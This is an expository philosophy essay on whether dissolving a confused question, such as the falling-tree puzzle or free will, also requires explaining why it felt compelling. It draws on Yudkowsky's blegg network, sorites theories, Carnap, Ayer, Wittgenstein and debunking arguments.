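# Explaining why a confused question felt compelling, as a requirement on dissolving it

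## What the demand asks for, shown on the falling tree

In philosophy, to dissolve a question is to show that it rests on a confusion and so needs no answer. This differs from setting the question aside as too hard, because someone who dissolves a question claims there was never anything to find out. Philosophers have tried this with free will, consciousness and many smaller puzzles. Some of them, along with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think a dissolution must also explain why the question seemed to need an answer.

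The requirement is easiest to see in a question with nothing at stake, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is in the forest to hear it. Yudkowsky used this old puzzle in a series of essays, written in early 2008 for the blog Overcoming Bias and later moved to the discussion site LessWrong. A person can answer the question, define its terms, prove it empty, or explain why people argue over it. Yudkowsky requires that somebody give that explanation, even when the proof of emptiness is sound.

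### Four responses to the tree

Most people start by answering the question, as do two characters Yudkowsky invents in *Disputing Definitions* (2008). Albert is sure the tree makes a sound, since every falling tree he has listened to made one and he doubts that the world changes when he looks away. Barry asks how there can be a sound that nobody hears. Albert says the energy of the fall has to go somewhere. Barry replies that without a nervous system in the forest there is no hearing, and so no sound. They end up insulting each other, though they never disagree about anything that happens in the forest.

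A more careful person defines the terms. If "sound" means vibrations in the air, the tree makes one, and if it means an experience of hearing, the tree does not. Albert and Barry get this far, but they find both meanings in the same dictionary. Yudkowsky advises dropping the disputed word and talking about vibrations and experiences, or coining a separate word for each. In his fable, a time traveller reaches them before the argument starts and asks how "sound" ought to be defined. Neither cares which definition is chosen. Albert thinks any will do if you keep to it, and Barry suggests flipping a coin. Yudkowsky expects the advice to end many such disputes, though not all.

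One can also prove the question empty. Albert and Barry anticipate exactly the same observations, so no observation bears on their dispute. A microphone in the forest, for example, would record the same thing whichever man is right. Yudkowsky accepts that the question about the tree is empty.

Albert and Barry agreed about everything that happened when the tree fell, and a quarter of an hour earlier they would have let a coin settle the meaning of "sound", but they argued about it anyway. Explaining why people argue over the tree means finding the mental process that produces the argument. Yudkowsky borrows this approach from psychologists who study heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people rely on and the errors that follow from them. They hold that a mistake often reveals more about how a mind works than a correct answer does, so he asks what sort of mind would make this mistake.

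### The demand

Yudkowsky, in *Dissolving the Question* (2008), turned this into a general requirement. He criticizes philosophers who refute a confused idea, publish the refutation and move on. If someone proved that free will is impossible, people would still think they have it, and the proof wouldn't explain what goes on in their heads when they think so.

The missing piece is what Yudkowsky calls a cognitive algorithm, a step-by-step account of the mental process that produces a judgment or a feeling. Most of the relevant judgments are intuitions, which are judgments or dispositions to judge that come before argument. Albert's "of course it does" is an intuition, and he finds his argument about energy afterwards. Yudkowsky writes that the work is complete when someone can walk through the process, describe how each intuition arises, and "decompose the confusion into smaller pieces not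 themselves confusing".

Most of the difficulty is in those last words. An account of the belief in free will that included the step "and then the person freely chooses" would fail, since that step contains the whole puzzle. An account whose only step was an unspecified brain process would fail too. Yudkowsky and Nesov warn against this lazy version of their own idea in *How An Algorithm Feels*, a LessWrong reference page. They say that replying that an algorithm does it, without the detailed walkthrough, might as well be an appeal to magic.

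The demand does not run all the way down to physics, though. In *Dissolving the Question* Yudkowsky speaks at one point of a flowchart and at another of a stack trace, the list a programmer reads to see which procedures a program was in the middle of running when it stopped. Either would do, if a reader could follow every line. He thinks that producing one is a good deal harder than refuting a mistake, and that a person who has the refutation and no flowchart should feel free to admit it. (He also treats any lingering sense of an open question as a sign that the work is unfinished, which is a more contestable test.)

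As an exercise, he asks readers to set aside whether people have free will, whether it is compatible with determinism and whether the idea makes sense, and to write out the process that generates the debate.

### Why a confusion exists and how it arises

Yudkowsky gives two examples of explanations that fail his test. The first is that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will may have had a more positive view of life and so left more descendants. The second, about the tree, is that people who called an argument meaningless may have seemed to concede it and lost status, so that humans now have an instinct to argue about the meanings of words.

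He calls the hunter-gatherer story bogus, but his objection would hold even if the story were true. Each story supplies a motive or an advantage, which in his terms gives a reason why the confusion exists but doesn't explain how it arises.

Faith in kindly ancestors would also have made a hunter-gatherer happier, so the evolutionary story cannot explain why people came to believe in free will in particular. The status story has the same problem with the tree. If people argued about meanings only to avoid losing face, they could argue just as well over a tree that falls in front of a crowd. Instead they argue over one that falls in a deserted forest, where there are vibrations but no one hears them, though vibrations and hearing nearly always occur together. A good account of how the confusion arises should predict this, which is a reason to prefer one even for someone who has no objection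 to evolutionary explanations in general.

### The substituted question

The words "why" and "how" can be a little confusing. *Righting a Wrong Question* (2008), which Yudkowsky published the following day, recommends asking "Why do I think I have free will?" rather than "Why do I have free will?" Here "why" refers to the chain of mental causes that led to the belief, which he had just been calling "how".

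Someone who asks why people have free will takes for granted that they do. If the idea turns out to be incoherent, an answer has nothing to describe. Asking instead why people think they have free will assumes only that they think so, which nobody disputes. That belief is an event in a brain, and it has causes whether or not free will exists. Yudkowsky makes the same swap for the questions of why time moves forward, why anyone is conscious and why reality exists.

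The chain of causes behind a belief may or may not include the thing believed in. A person may think she is wearing socks because she is, while a traveller may think he sees a lake because of a mirage. Asking why someone holds a belief therefore doesn't presuppose that the original question was confused. A defender of free will and a sceptic can both ask why people believe in free will without first conceding anything.

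Yudkowsky guarantees only that an answer exists, and concedes that finding it may not be easy. The guarantee also depends on thoughts having causes. An early commenter on the essay asked why he should take it as guaranteed that he thinks things for a reason, and not for no reason at all. Another replied that a person's thoughts contain patterns that would be very unlikely to arise by coincidence. That seems a sufficient answer for a belief as common and stable as the belief in free will.

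Yudkowsky objects that the answer "I think I have free will because I have it", even if true, doesn't explain how having free will would lead to the belief. With sight, physics and biology explain each step from the object to the retina to the visual cortex. He asks where in the brain the corresponding detector of free will is, and how it would interact with what it detects. The same objection applies to the sceptic's answer, "I think I have free will because I'm under an illusion", which doesn't explain how the illusion arises.

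### The category network

Yudkowsky does offer steps for the tree. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008) opens with the argument over the tree, then turns to an imaginary sorting job from an earlier essay of his. Workers at a conveyor belt separate blue, furry, egg-shaped objects, called bleggs, from smooth red cubes, called rubes. Bleggs usually contain vanadium and glow in the dark, and rubes usually contain palladium, but about 2% of the blue eggs also contain palladium.

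A worker who needs to know which bin one of these odd eggs goes in should treat it as a rube, because the factory sorts the objects for their metal, but a worker who needs to know whether it will glow in the dark should treat it as a blegg, because the odd eggs glow as reliably as the rest. Yudkowsky calls "is it a blegg?" a disguised query because in both cases it stands in for another question.

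Suppose the worker now checks the object's colour, shape, texture, glow, metal and every other feature. Asking whether it is a blegg is no longer a way to ask about a feature the worker hasn't observed. Someone may still feel an urge to ask whether it is *really* a blegg. This is a residual question, one that still feels open after every fact that could bear on it is known.

To explain the urge, Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008) compares two designs for a small artificial neural network, a set of simple units that send numerical signals to one another. In Network 1, each feature has a unit, and every unit connects to every other. Blue makes egg-shaped more likely, egg-shaped makes vanadium more likely, and so on. No unit stands for "blegg". In Network 2, the feature units connect only to a central unit, which stands for the category. Signals run from the observed features to the central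 unit, and from there to the unobserved ones.

Network 2 needs five connections for five features, where Network 1 needs ten, and 100 connections for a hundred features, where Network 1 needs 4,950. It is also faster, because it makes a prediction with one pass in and one pass out. Signals in Network 1 go round in loops, so it can take a long time to settle and may count the same evidence twice. For example, a hint of glow raises the expectation of vanadium, which raises the expectation of glow. The drawback of the central unit is that Network 2 handles exceptions badly. If red objects never glowed, even when they had every other mark of a blegg, Network 1 could represent that easily, but Network 2 could not. Yudkowsky thinks this drawback is small, because animals halfway between a cat and a dog are rare.

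Some arithmetic makes the leftover visible. In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that with suitable units and weights Network 2 performs exactly the same calculation as Naive Bayes, a standard method of classification. The method assumes that once you know the category, one feature carries no further information about another. Lascarides, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives the formula, which in the present notation reads:

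P(category, features) = P(category) × P(feature 1 | category) × … × P(feature n | category)

Suppose an object on the belt has only four features. It is blue and egg-shaped, like a typical blegg, but smooth with palladium inside, like a typical rube. Bleggs and rubes are equally common on the belt. Each typical blegg feature has a probability of 0.95 in bleggs and 0.05 in rubes, and these probabilities are reversed for typical rube features. The figures are invented for illustration and don't come from Yudkowsky.

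Blegg: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00113

Rube: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00113

The two products are equal, so the probability that the object is a blegg is 0.5, the same as before anyone looked at it. It does not stay there throughout:

| Observed so far | Odds, blegg to rube | Probability of blegg | Prediction for the next feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | Blue: 0.5 |
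| Blue | 19 : 1 | 0.95 | Egg-shaped: 0.905 |
| Blue, egg-shaped | 361 : 1 | 0.997 | Furred: 0.948 |
| Blue, egg-shaped, smooth | 19 : 1 | 0.95 | Vanadium: 0.905 |
| Blue, egg-shaped, smooth, palladium | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | No feature left |

The category helps a worker make predictions until she has made the last observation. If she has seen that an object is blue, egg-shaped and smooth, she should assign a probability of 0.905 to its containing vanadium. If a reliable colleague then told her that the object was a blegg, the probability would rise to 0.95, and if told it was a rube, she should lower it to 0.05. Once she has cut the object open and found palladium, the colleague's news would no longer help. She already knows the colour, shape and texture, and the probability of vanadium is 0 whether the object is a blegg or a rube, so she could set the central unit to 1 or 0 without changing any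 prediction.

The case would be different if there were a fifth feature she hadn't checked, such as whether the object glows. The network would give glowing a probability of 0.5, and learning the category would shift that to 0.95 or 0.05, so "is it a blegg?" would be a sensible way to ask about the glow. Many everyday categories also predict features that an observer hasn't checked. A cat's fur, whiskers and teeth have a common cause in its DNA, and a person who wonders whether an odd-looking animal is really a cat may be wondering about something a laboratory could check, in which case her question isn't residual until she has the test results.

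Yudkowsky claims that a mind organised like Network 2 experiences the leftover unit as an open question about the object. In Network 1, the same four observations fix every unit, so a mind organised that way would feel that there was nothing more to ask. His real-life example is Pluto. Astronomers know its orbit, shape and mass, but people still ask whether it is a planet. The falling tree follows the same pattern. "Sound" is the central category, vibrations and hearing are the features, and in a deserted forest there are vibrations but no hearing.

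### Why the question seems to be about the tree

People don't experience any of this as a fact about themselves. A person who looks at a green cup thinks that the cup is green, not that her visual cortex has put together a green picture. Likewise, Albert thinks that the tree made a sound, and it doesn't occur to him that his category for sounds is active.

Mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world is called mind projection. Yudkowsky, in *Mind Projection Fallacy* (2008), credits the term to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who was mainly concerned with probability. LessWrong's entry *Mind projection fallacy* (2025) gives the example of a coin that you have flipped and covered with your hand. You give heads a probability of 50%, but the coin already shows one face or the other, so the 50% describes your knowledge and not the coin. The 0.5 in the blegg example also describes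 an observer, but in that case there is no hidden fact to uncover, as there is with the coin.

Mind projection also explains why Albert and Barry reach for the dictionary. A person who hears someone shout "tiger" needs to think of a tiger at once, so in *Feel the Meaning* (2008) Yudkowsky pictures a direct connection from the unit that recognises the word to the unit at the centre of the category. The word and the category then feel like nearly the same thing, and the meaning feels like a property of the word itself. So the two men argue over what "sound" really means as they might argue over whether an apple is red or green. Yudkowsky cites this essay in *Dissolving the Question* as an example of explaining how a confusion arises.

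### A model of the mistake

The network is a model of the mistake, not established neuroscience. Yudkowsky writes in *Neural Categories* that neither design is biologically realistic, and he offers only a "fair guess" that the brain is in some sense closer to Network 2. Elsewhere he calls the dangling unit a metaphor. He reasons that such a design is fast, uses few resources and is easy to scale up, and that natural selection tends to favour designs of that kind. This argument about what would have suited a brain is not based on measurements of one.

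The model also has a flaw if taken literally. Yudkowsky writes in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* that the activation of the central unit can still vary after someone has observed all the features. But in a Naive Bayes network with fixed weights, the features fully determine the central value, which is 0.5 in the worked example only because the evidence balances. The evidence doesn't balance in Yudkowsky's own example, where the object is blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible, opaque and glowing, and only the palladium counts against its being a blegg. If all seven features have the 0.95 and 0.05 values used above, the odds are 19 to the fifth power, or about 2.5 million to one, in favour of blegg. A mind running that calculation should conclude that the object is a blegg and stop wondering about it.

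But the weights can still vary, and this may be the better reading. In the same essay Yudkowsky remarks that people who fight over the definition of "planet" are arguing about how to wire the central unit. That fits Albert and Barry, who have each made up their minds. Suppose Albert's category depends mainly on vibrations, which have a probability of 0.99 when there is a sound and 0.01 when there is none, while for hearing the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. In the deserted forest he has vibrations and no hearing. The odds of a sound are then 99 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8), or about 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Barry, with the two pairs of figures swapped, arrives at 0.04. Both men are confident, though they have the same observations and nothing left to predict. The model thus covers both a single person who can't decide and two people who have each decided but disagree. Yudkowsky's talk of a leftover question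 fits the undecided person more naturally than the pair.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why a value of 0.5 would feel like anything, so Yudkowsky has to add that a mind containing such a structure feels that the question is still open. Without that addition, the network might explain why people give different verdicts on the tree, but not why the question still bothers someone who has heard the proof that it is empty.

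A commenter under the essay had a more practical doubt. Phrases such as "in name only" and "a rose by any other name" suggest that people worked out long ago, without any theory of neurons, that they confuse labels with things. Another reader reported having always found the Pluto debate close to nonsensical. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky distinguishes rejecting a concept from understanding the process behind it. The first commenter could accept that distinction and still doubt that anyone needs to understand the process to recognise the mistake.

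## Whether a refutation is incomplete without the explanation

The commenter's doubt was about recognising a mistake. Yudkowsky doesn't disagree on that point, because he considers a refutation without a flowchart unfinished rather than wrong. Others have wanted the explanation for different reasons.

Someone might hold that Albert and Barry aren't justified in dropping their question about the tree until they know why it felt compelling. A weaker claim is that they may drop it now, but anyone studying the question still has to explain why it felt compelling. A third claim is that the question will keep bothering people until they understand where it came from. The first claim is about evidence, the second about the scope of an inquiry and the third about a state of mind, so an argument for one may not support the others.

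### Being justified in rejecting the question

"What is the largest prime number?" has no answer, and nobody needs to know why someone might expect one in order to accept Euclid's proof of this. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. The primes up to 13, for example, give 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Someone might plausibly expect a last prime because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Twenty-five of the first hundred numbers are prime, but only six of the hundred after a million.

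A defender of the demand might answer that no one ever found the question about primes very compelling. But absolute simultaneity was so compelling that, until 1905, physicists took for granted that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on the observer. Albert Einstein then assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that light has the same speed for all of them. It follows that observers moving relative to one another can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous without either being wrong. The derivation doesn't depend on why anyone had believed otherwise.

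One reply is that physicists had an explanation, which Einstein gave in *Physics and Reality* (1936). In daily life people can neglect the time light takes to reach them, so they don't distinguish between seeing two events at the same time and the events happening at the same time. Light crosses a ten-metre room in about 33 billionths of a second, far too short a time for anyone to notice.

But this shows only that an explanation was available. In 1676 the astronomer Ole Rømer inferred from the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that light takes time to travel. For more than two centuries afterwards, astronomers corrected for the delay but still believed in absolute simultaneity, until Einstein's argument made them give it up.

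The delay also leaves part of the belief unexplained, because observers who correct for it still disagree about which events are simultaneous. Suppose one observer judges two events a distance x apart to be simultaneous. A second observer, moving at an everyday speed v along the line between them, will judge that they happened about vx/c² apart in time, where c is the speed of light. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second and events 1,000 kilometres apart, the gap is a third of a billionth of a second. The small size of this gap explains much better than the delay does why nobody had ever come across a failure of absolute simultaneity. But the formula comes from relativity, so physicists can't have needed this explanation before they were justified in accepting relativity.

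Thinking about the origins of the belief may have helped Einstein find his argument. In his *Autobiographical Notes* he wrote that the assumption of absolute time had gone unrecognised in the unconscious, and that reading David Hume and Ernst Mach helped him expose it. That is a good reason to look for such explanations, but it doesn't make them part of the case for the conclusion.

A proof or a well-tested physical theory gives unusually strong grounds for rejecting a claim. Most philosophical refutations are weaker, and when the claim they reject still seems true, that is some evidence against them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives a principle even odds of being true, then meets an argument that favours its falsehood by 20 to 1. The principle also seems obvious to her. If 90% of true principles and 5% of false ones seem obvious to her, its obviousness favours its truth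 by 18 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that the principle is false are 20 to 18, a probability of about 53%.

Now she learns of a mental process that would have made this principle seem obvious 90% of the time even if it were false. Its obviousness is no longer evidence either way, so her probability that it is false rises to 95%. If the argument had favoured falsity by 10,000 to 1, that probability would have been 99.8% without any explanation. So whether she needs the explanation depends on how strong the rest of her case is.

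In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that if heat is molecular motion, it couldn't have been anything else, because the words "heat" and "molecular motion" each pick out the same thing in every possible situation. Yet it seems that heat might have turned out to be something different. Kripke explains this by the way people first identified heat, which was by the sensation it causes. They can imagine something other than molecular motion causing that sensation, and they mistake this for imagining heat without molecular motion. Only the way molecular motion feels could have been different.

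He then considers philosophers who identify pain with a brain state, conventionally the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Here too it seems that one could exist without the other. To explain this away in the same way, these philosophers would have to describe a situation in which something feels like pain but isn't. Kripke argues that there is no such situation, because anything that feels like pain is pain. They therefore have to find a different explanation or give up the identity. Kripke thought this was a strong argument against the identity, though he still regarded the mind-body problem as wide open. Some materialists have since proposed that the two seem separable because people have two unconnected ways of thinking about a single state.

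The missing explanation weakens the case that pain is a brain state more than it would have weakened the case that heat is molecular motion, because the rest of the case about pain is weaker. Physicists can work out what heat does from how molecules move. Evidence that pain always accompanies a certain brain state fits both the view that they are the same thing and the view that they are two things that always occur together. The feeling that one could occur without the other is therefore a large part of the evidence, and anyone who dismisses it needs a reason.

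In some cases the explanation might be the whole refutation. Coakley (2023), in *What’s the Best Way to Resolve a Plausibility Paradox?*, considers arguments that lead from very plausible premises to an implausible conclusion. If accepting the premises does require accepting the conclusion, he thinks the best resolution would be to show that the paradox relies on a framing effect, in which wording influences judgment. One replaces the premises with functionally equivalent ones, and the conclusion stops seeming implausible. If its implausibility was the only reason to reject the conclusion, explaining the framing effect is enough to resolve the paradox.

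### Finishing the inquiry

Philosophers who work on paradoxes often hold that a refutation can be right but unfinished. Stephen Schiffer called a finished one a happy-face solution. *Towards an Unhappy-Face Solution to the Sorites Paradox* summarises such a solution as one that points out the mistake in the paradox and then "removes the air of plausibility from the mistake". Greenough (2018), in *Neutralism and Conceptual Engineering*, treats both parts as the standard requirement. Under this requirement, a philosopher who accepts the strange conclusion must also explain why it seemed so implausible.

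The paradox philosophers have studied most closely in this way is the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff 1997) gives a version about weight. A man who weighs 100 pounds is thin, and a thin man who gains an ounce is still thin. Applying the second premise 6,400 times leads to the conclusion that the man is still thin after gaining 400 pounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that the heap version runs in both directions, so it appears to show both that no number of grains makes a heap and that any number does.

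Most philosophers reject the premise about the single ounce or grain. Delia Graff (later Delia Graff Fara) rejects it too, but she doesn't think that rejecting it solves the paradox. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000) separates three questions that a solution might address. Someone who rejects the premise has to say whether there is then a sharp boundary (such as a last ounce at which the man is thin), why nobody can find the step that fails, and why people were so inclined to accept the premise. She calls the third the Psychological Question.

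If a theory doesn't explain why the premise looked true, Graff writes, it need not be rejected for that reason, but it can't count as a complete solution without a supplement. So she holds that the explanation is needed to finish the inquiry, but not that it is needed for justification. Her colleagues' practice fits this view, since they all reject the premise but disagree about why it looked true.

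Others had asked why the premise is appealing before Graff did. Wright (1987), in *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox*, recalls two papers from the 1970s in which he traced its plausibility to an assumption he called the "governing view". Roughly, it holds that speakers follow rules for using words and can discover the rules by reflecting on how they learn and apply those words. People apply "heap" at a glance, so it is hard to see how any rule they follow could depend on a single grain.

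Graff sets strict standards for an answer, as her response to Kit Fine's theory shows. Fine counts a sentence containing a vague word as true if it would be true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. "Some ounce makes the difference" is then true, because each way of making the word precise puts the boundary at some ounce, though different ways put it at different ounces. Fine suggests that people accept the false premise that no ounce makes the difference partly because the place where it fails is arbitrary. Graff answers that if she keeps tugging someone's ear, one of the tugs will make him angry, and which one is somewhat arbitrary, yet this doesn't tempt her to believe that if n tugs don't anger him, n + 1 won't either.

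She objects to Fine's other suggestion, that the place where the premise fails shifts from one way of drawing the boundary to another. This may explain why people don't see that the premise is false, she says, but not why they think it is true.

Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it is. His theory explains why people can't find it. But people also believe of each particular place that the boundary isn't there, and according to Graff, Williamson has no explanation for that belief.

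She begins her own answer by observing that people can apply a vague word by different standards on different occasions. She proposes that if the similarity between two things stands out, any permissible standard must treat them alike. Her example is an art collector with one room for red paintings and another for orange ones, who receives a canvas that shades from red to orange. If the collector cuts it in two without thinking, she will probably end up with one red half and one orange half. But if she deliberates, she compares the pigment on either side of each possible cut and finds it too similar to divide.

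The heap paradox works the same way. When someone considers whether a man can be tall while a man one millimetre shorter is not, comparing the two makes their similarity stand out, and this makes it true that either both are tall or neither is. Each instance is true while people are checking it, so they accept the general premise. The boundary, she writes, "can never be where we are looking". Whether or not this explanation is correct, it has the step-by-step form that Yudkowsky asks for.

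Patrick Grim offers different steps. Grim (1997), in *A Fuzzy Fairly Happy Face*, imagines giving the actor Yul Brynner 20,000 new hairs one at a time, and treats baldness as a matter of degree. On the rule he uses, a statement "if p then q" loses as much truth as p exceeds q. If each hair lowered the degree to which Brynner is bald by 0.00005, each statement of the form "if he was bald before this hair, he is bald after it" would be true to degree 0.99995. People round that up to true, just as they accept that a friend who arrives at 12:01 has come at noon. Over 20,000 steps the tiny losses add up to 1. (Grim doesn't believe in exact degrees of baldness, and these figures only illustrate the rule.)

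Graff doubts explanations of this type because, without an account of what degrees of truth are, nobody has shown that people would naturally mistake a high degree for the highest. The comparison with lunch also seems imperfect. The friend will admit, if asked, that he was a minute late, but people asked to be strict about a single hair usually still say it makes no difference. Graff's own proposal has also met objections, including Stanley's (2003) in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*.

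Schiffer thinks some paradoxes have no happy-face solution. In *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness* (2015), he points out that someone who is a girl at nine is not a girl at forty, which seems to imply that her girlhood ends at one particular second out of nearly a billion. He thinks every vague word seems to have no precise boundary because it seems to tolerate tiny changes. In an unhappy-face solution, one stops looking for a single faulty premise and attributes the paradox to conflicting rules in the concept itself. The solution is weak if a better concept could replace the conflicted one, and strong if people must learn to live with the conflict. According to Greenough, Schiffer thinks the heap paradox and scepticism about knowledge allow weak solutions, while free will may require a strong one.

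On this view, a person who understands the concept is disposed to accept each of its rules, and so finds each premise of the paradox compelling. A philosopher can therefore explain the paradox's pull even when there is no refutation of the usual sort, which rejects a particular premise, so the explanation is more than an addition to a refutation.

The explanation can also count against a refutation. Contextualists about knowledge hold that the standards for saying "I know" vary with the conversation. A sceptic who mentions elaborate deceptions raises the standards, and people who don't notice the change think they have learned that they never knew anything. Kirby, in a prize essay for the Florida Philosophical Association, credits contextualists with both resolving the puzzle and explaining how it arises. But Schiffer objected that their account requires ordinary speakers to be badly mistaken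 about what they mean by "know". If he is right, contextualists also have a reason to doubt their resolution, since it depends on a mistake that people probably don't make. Anyone who says that a belief is false has to accept that something explains why people hold it, even if they don't know what the explanation is.

A. J. Ayer didn't think a refutation had to explain why the confused question felt compelling. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that a sentence has factual meaning for someone only if they know what observations would lead them to accept or reject it. He wrote that to dispose of metaphysics, a philosopher need only state this criterion and show that the metaphysician's sentences fail it. Rudolf Carnap had argued similarly in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932). His main example was Martin Heidegger's claim that the nothing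 "nothings". Carnap considered this neither true nor false, but a string of words that a logically correct language wouldn't allow.

Yet both men also explained where the nonsense came from. Carnap pointed out that "nothing is outside" has the same grammar as "rain is outside", which makes it easy to treat "nothing" as the name of something. Ayer described a superstition that there must be an entity for every grammatical subject. Carnap also asked why so many able people had devoted themselves to metaphysics if it was meaningless, and answered that it expresses an attitude to life, which art expresses better. His point about grammar explains how the mistake arises, but his answer about attitudes to life is closer to the motives that Yudkowsky considers insufficient.

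Neither Carnap nor Ayer thought that the verdict of meaninglessness depended on these diagnoses, and they were right about the logic. A refutation is incomplete only in relation to something else one wants to know. Proving the question meaningless ends an inquiry into whether the nothing does anything, but it hardly begins to explain why Heidegger and his readers took the question seriously.

The best reason for wanting the explanation is that the mistake may recur. Seeing that Albert and Barry anticipate the same observations is enough to know that their argument about the tree is empty. But somebody who thinks the argument comes from a category whose usual features don't all occur together in this case can also predict a similar argument about Pluto. Carnap and Ayer had a further reason to want an explanation, because critics soon asked what observations could verify the two philosophers'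 own criterion of meaning. Their verdicts therefore never had the certainty of Euclid's proof, and a good diagnosis would have helped to support them.

### No longer being troubled

Carnap expected even readers who accepted his argument to be left with an uncomfortable sense of strangeness. Yudkowsky's *Dissolving the Question* likewise says that proving people confused may not make them feel less confused. Whether explaining why the question felt compelling works better is a factual matter, and his evidence is mostly his own experience of questions going away.

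The Müller-Lyer illusion is a useful test case, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins pointing outwards. Measuring them with a ruler justifies the belief that they are equal. Psychologists have proposed explanations for more than a century without agreeing on one, and a person who has studied them all still sees one line as longer, so an explanation doesn't always remove an appearance. But people who have measured the lines stop wondering which is longer because of the measurement, without needing a psychological explanation.

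The heap paradox still bothers people who are sure that its premise is false. One difference may be that they have no equivalent of a ruler, since nobody can point to the grain where the premise fails. Greenough distinguishes how easily people catch a paradox from how hard it is to cure. A natural slip may be easy to correct, while another paradox may take hold slowly and then be very hard to cure. For stubborn cases, he therefore adds a third requirement, that we explain why the paradox has resisted treatment for so long. Explaining why the premise looked true at first doesn't automatically do this.

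Ludwig Wittgenstein cared more than any of these philosophers about ending the trouble, and he opposed using a theory to do it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he wrote that philosophical problems should disappear completely, and compared a philosopher's treatment of a question to the treatment of an illness. But he also wrote that philosophers should offer no hypotheses and must replace explanation with description. On his view, they should describe how people use words, which any competent speaker already knows but can lose sight of.

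Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933 and 1934, contains an example. Augustine wondered how anyone can measure time, since the past is gone, the future hasn't arrived and the present has no length. Wittgenstein suggests that Augustine was thinking of measuring a length, as if time were a moving band of which we can see only a small piece. People measure time in other ways, such as with clocks, and once someone sees those ways clearly, nothing puzzling remains.

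This is less opposed to Yudkowsky's demand than it sounds. If Augustine was misled by the comparison with length, that is a fact about his mind, and it explains how his puzzle arose. The explanation needs no theory of the brain, and if it removes the puzzle, then a flowchart isn't always necessary for relief. Wittgenstein and Yudkowsky differ more over how to tell that a diagnosis is right. In the *Big Typescript*, a long work from 1933 that he never published, Wittgenstein compares the matter with psychoanalysis and says that a diagnosis is correct only if the puzzled person acknowledges it. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have dissolved a question will know it, but warns that people who feel they have may be wrong. The warning seems justified, because someone could stop being puzzled after accepting a comparison that had nothing to do with her confusion as its source.

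## When explaining a belief gives a reason to drop it

All beliefs have causes, including true ones, so explaining a belief isn't in itself a reason to give it up. In *Righting a Wrong Question*, Yudkowsky traces his belief that he is wearing socks to the socks. He thinks this is as it should be, because nobody can get information about something without interacting with it.

A traveller who sees a mirage believes there is a lake ahead because light from the sky bends in the hot air above the sand. A lake plays no part in causing her belief. Yudkowsky describes such a belief as "not just explained, but explained away".

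A commenter under the essay complained that Yudkowsky had left out the hardest step, which is how the visual cortex recognises socks when they may be blurred, turned round or full of holes. The complaint is fair, but the gap gives him no reason to doubt his belief about his socks. He can know that the socks helped cause the belief without understanding every step in between. Telling socks from a mirage is therefore easier than giving the full walkthrough he demands, and someone might be right to drop a belief after hearing only a sketchy account of where it came from.

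A debunking account explains a belief in a way that removes support for it, because the belief's truth plays no part in producing it. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) surveys how philosophers have used such accounts against beliefs about morality, mathematics, colour, religion, time and much else. In its opening example, a reader believes a book about events on a distant planet, then hears that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planets. The book might still be accurate by chance, but she no longer has a reason to think so.

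### The general argument

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, sets out the argument in a form that fits any subject, though as a philosopher of mind he wants to know whether it works against beliefs about consciousness. With X for the subject, it runs:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about X that is independent of X.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
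3. So our beliefs about X are not justified.

The idea behind the second premise is that if X has nothing to do with why people hold the beliefs, they could be right only by luck.

Morality is a common target. Gilbert Harman, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail and thinks "there goes a proton" with a passer-by who sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that it is wrong. We usually need a proton to explain the physicist's thought, but we seem to need only the passer-by's upbringing and psychology to explain hers. Sterelny and Fraser summarise this line of thought by saying that moral facts turn out to be redundant.

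Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, compares two evolutionary explanations of why people nearly everywhere think that if someone has helped you, you have a reason to help them in return. On what she calls the tracking account, this judgment is true, and ancestors who could grasp such truths left more descendants. On the adaptive link account, the judgment merely connected a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex connects a hot surface with pulling one's hand away. Ancestors who returned favours did better, whether or not the judgment was true. Street prefers the second account, partly because it does not need to assume that such truths exist.

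She compares relying on natural selection to find independent moral truths with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. It might get there, but only by chance. She still accepts that there are moral truths, but concludes that they depend on what people value, so her argument counts only against the view that they don't.

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce drew the more sceptical conclusion that moral beliefs are unjustified. He imagines a person who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that the belief came from a pill somebody slipped them. They should lose confidence in the belief, even though it is true.

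### Four kinds of independence

Chalmers distinguishes four senses of "independent" in the first premise, and much depends on which one is meant. An explanation is descriptively independent of X if it doesn't mention X. It is modally independent if everything in it could exist without X. It is causally independent if X plays no causal role in the processes the explanation describes, and constitutively independent if X neither makes up any part of those processes nor consists of them.

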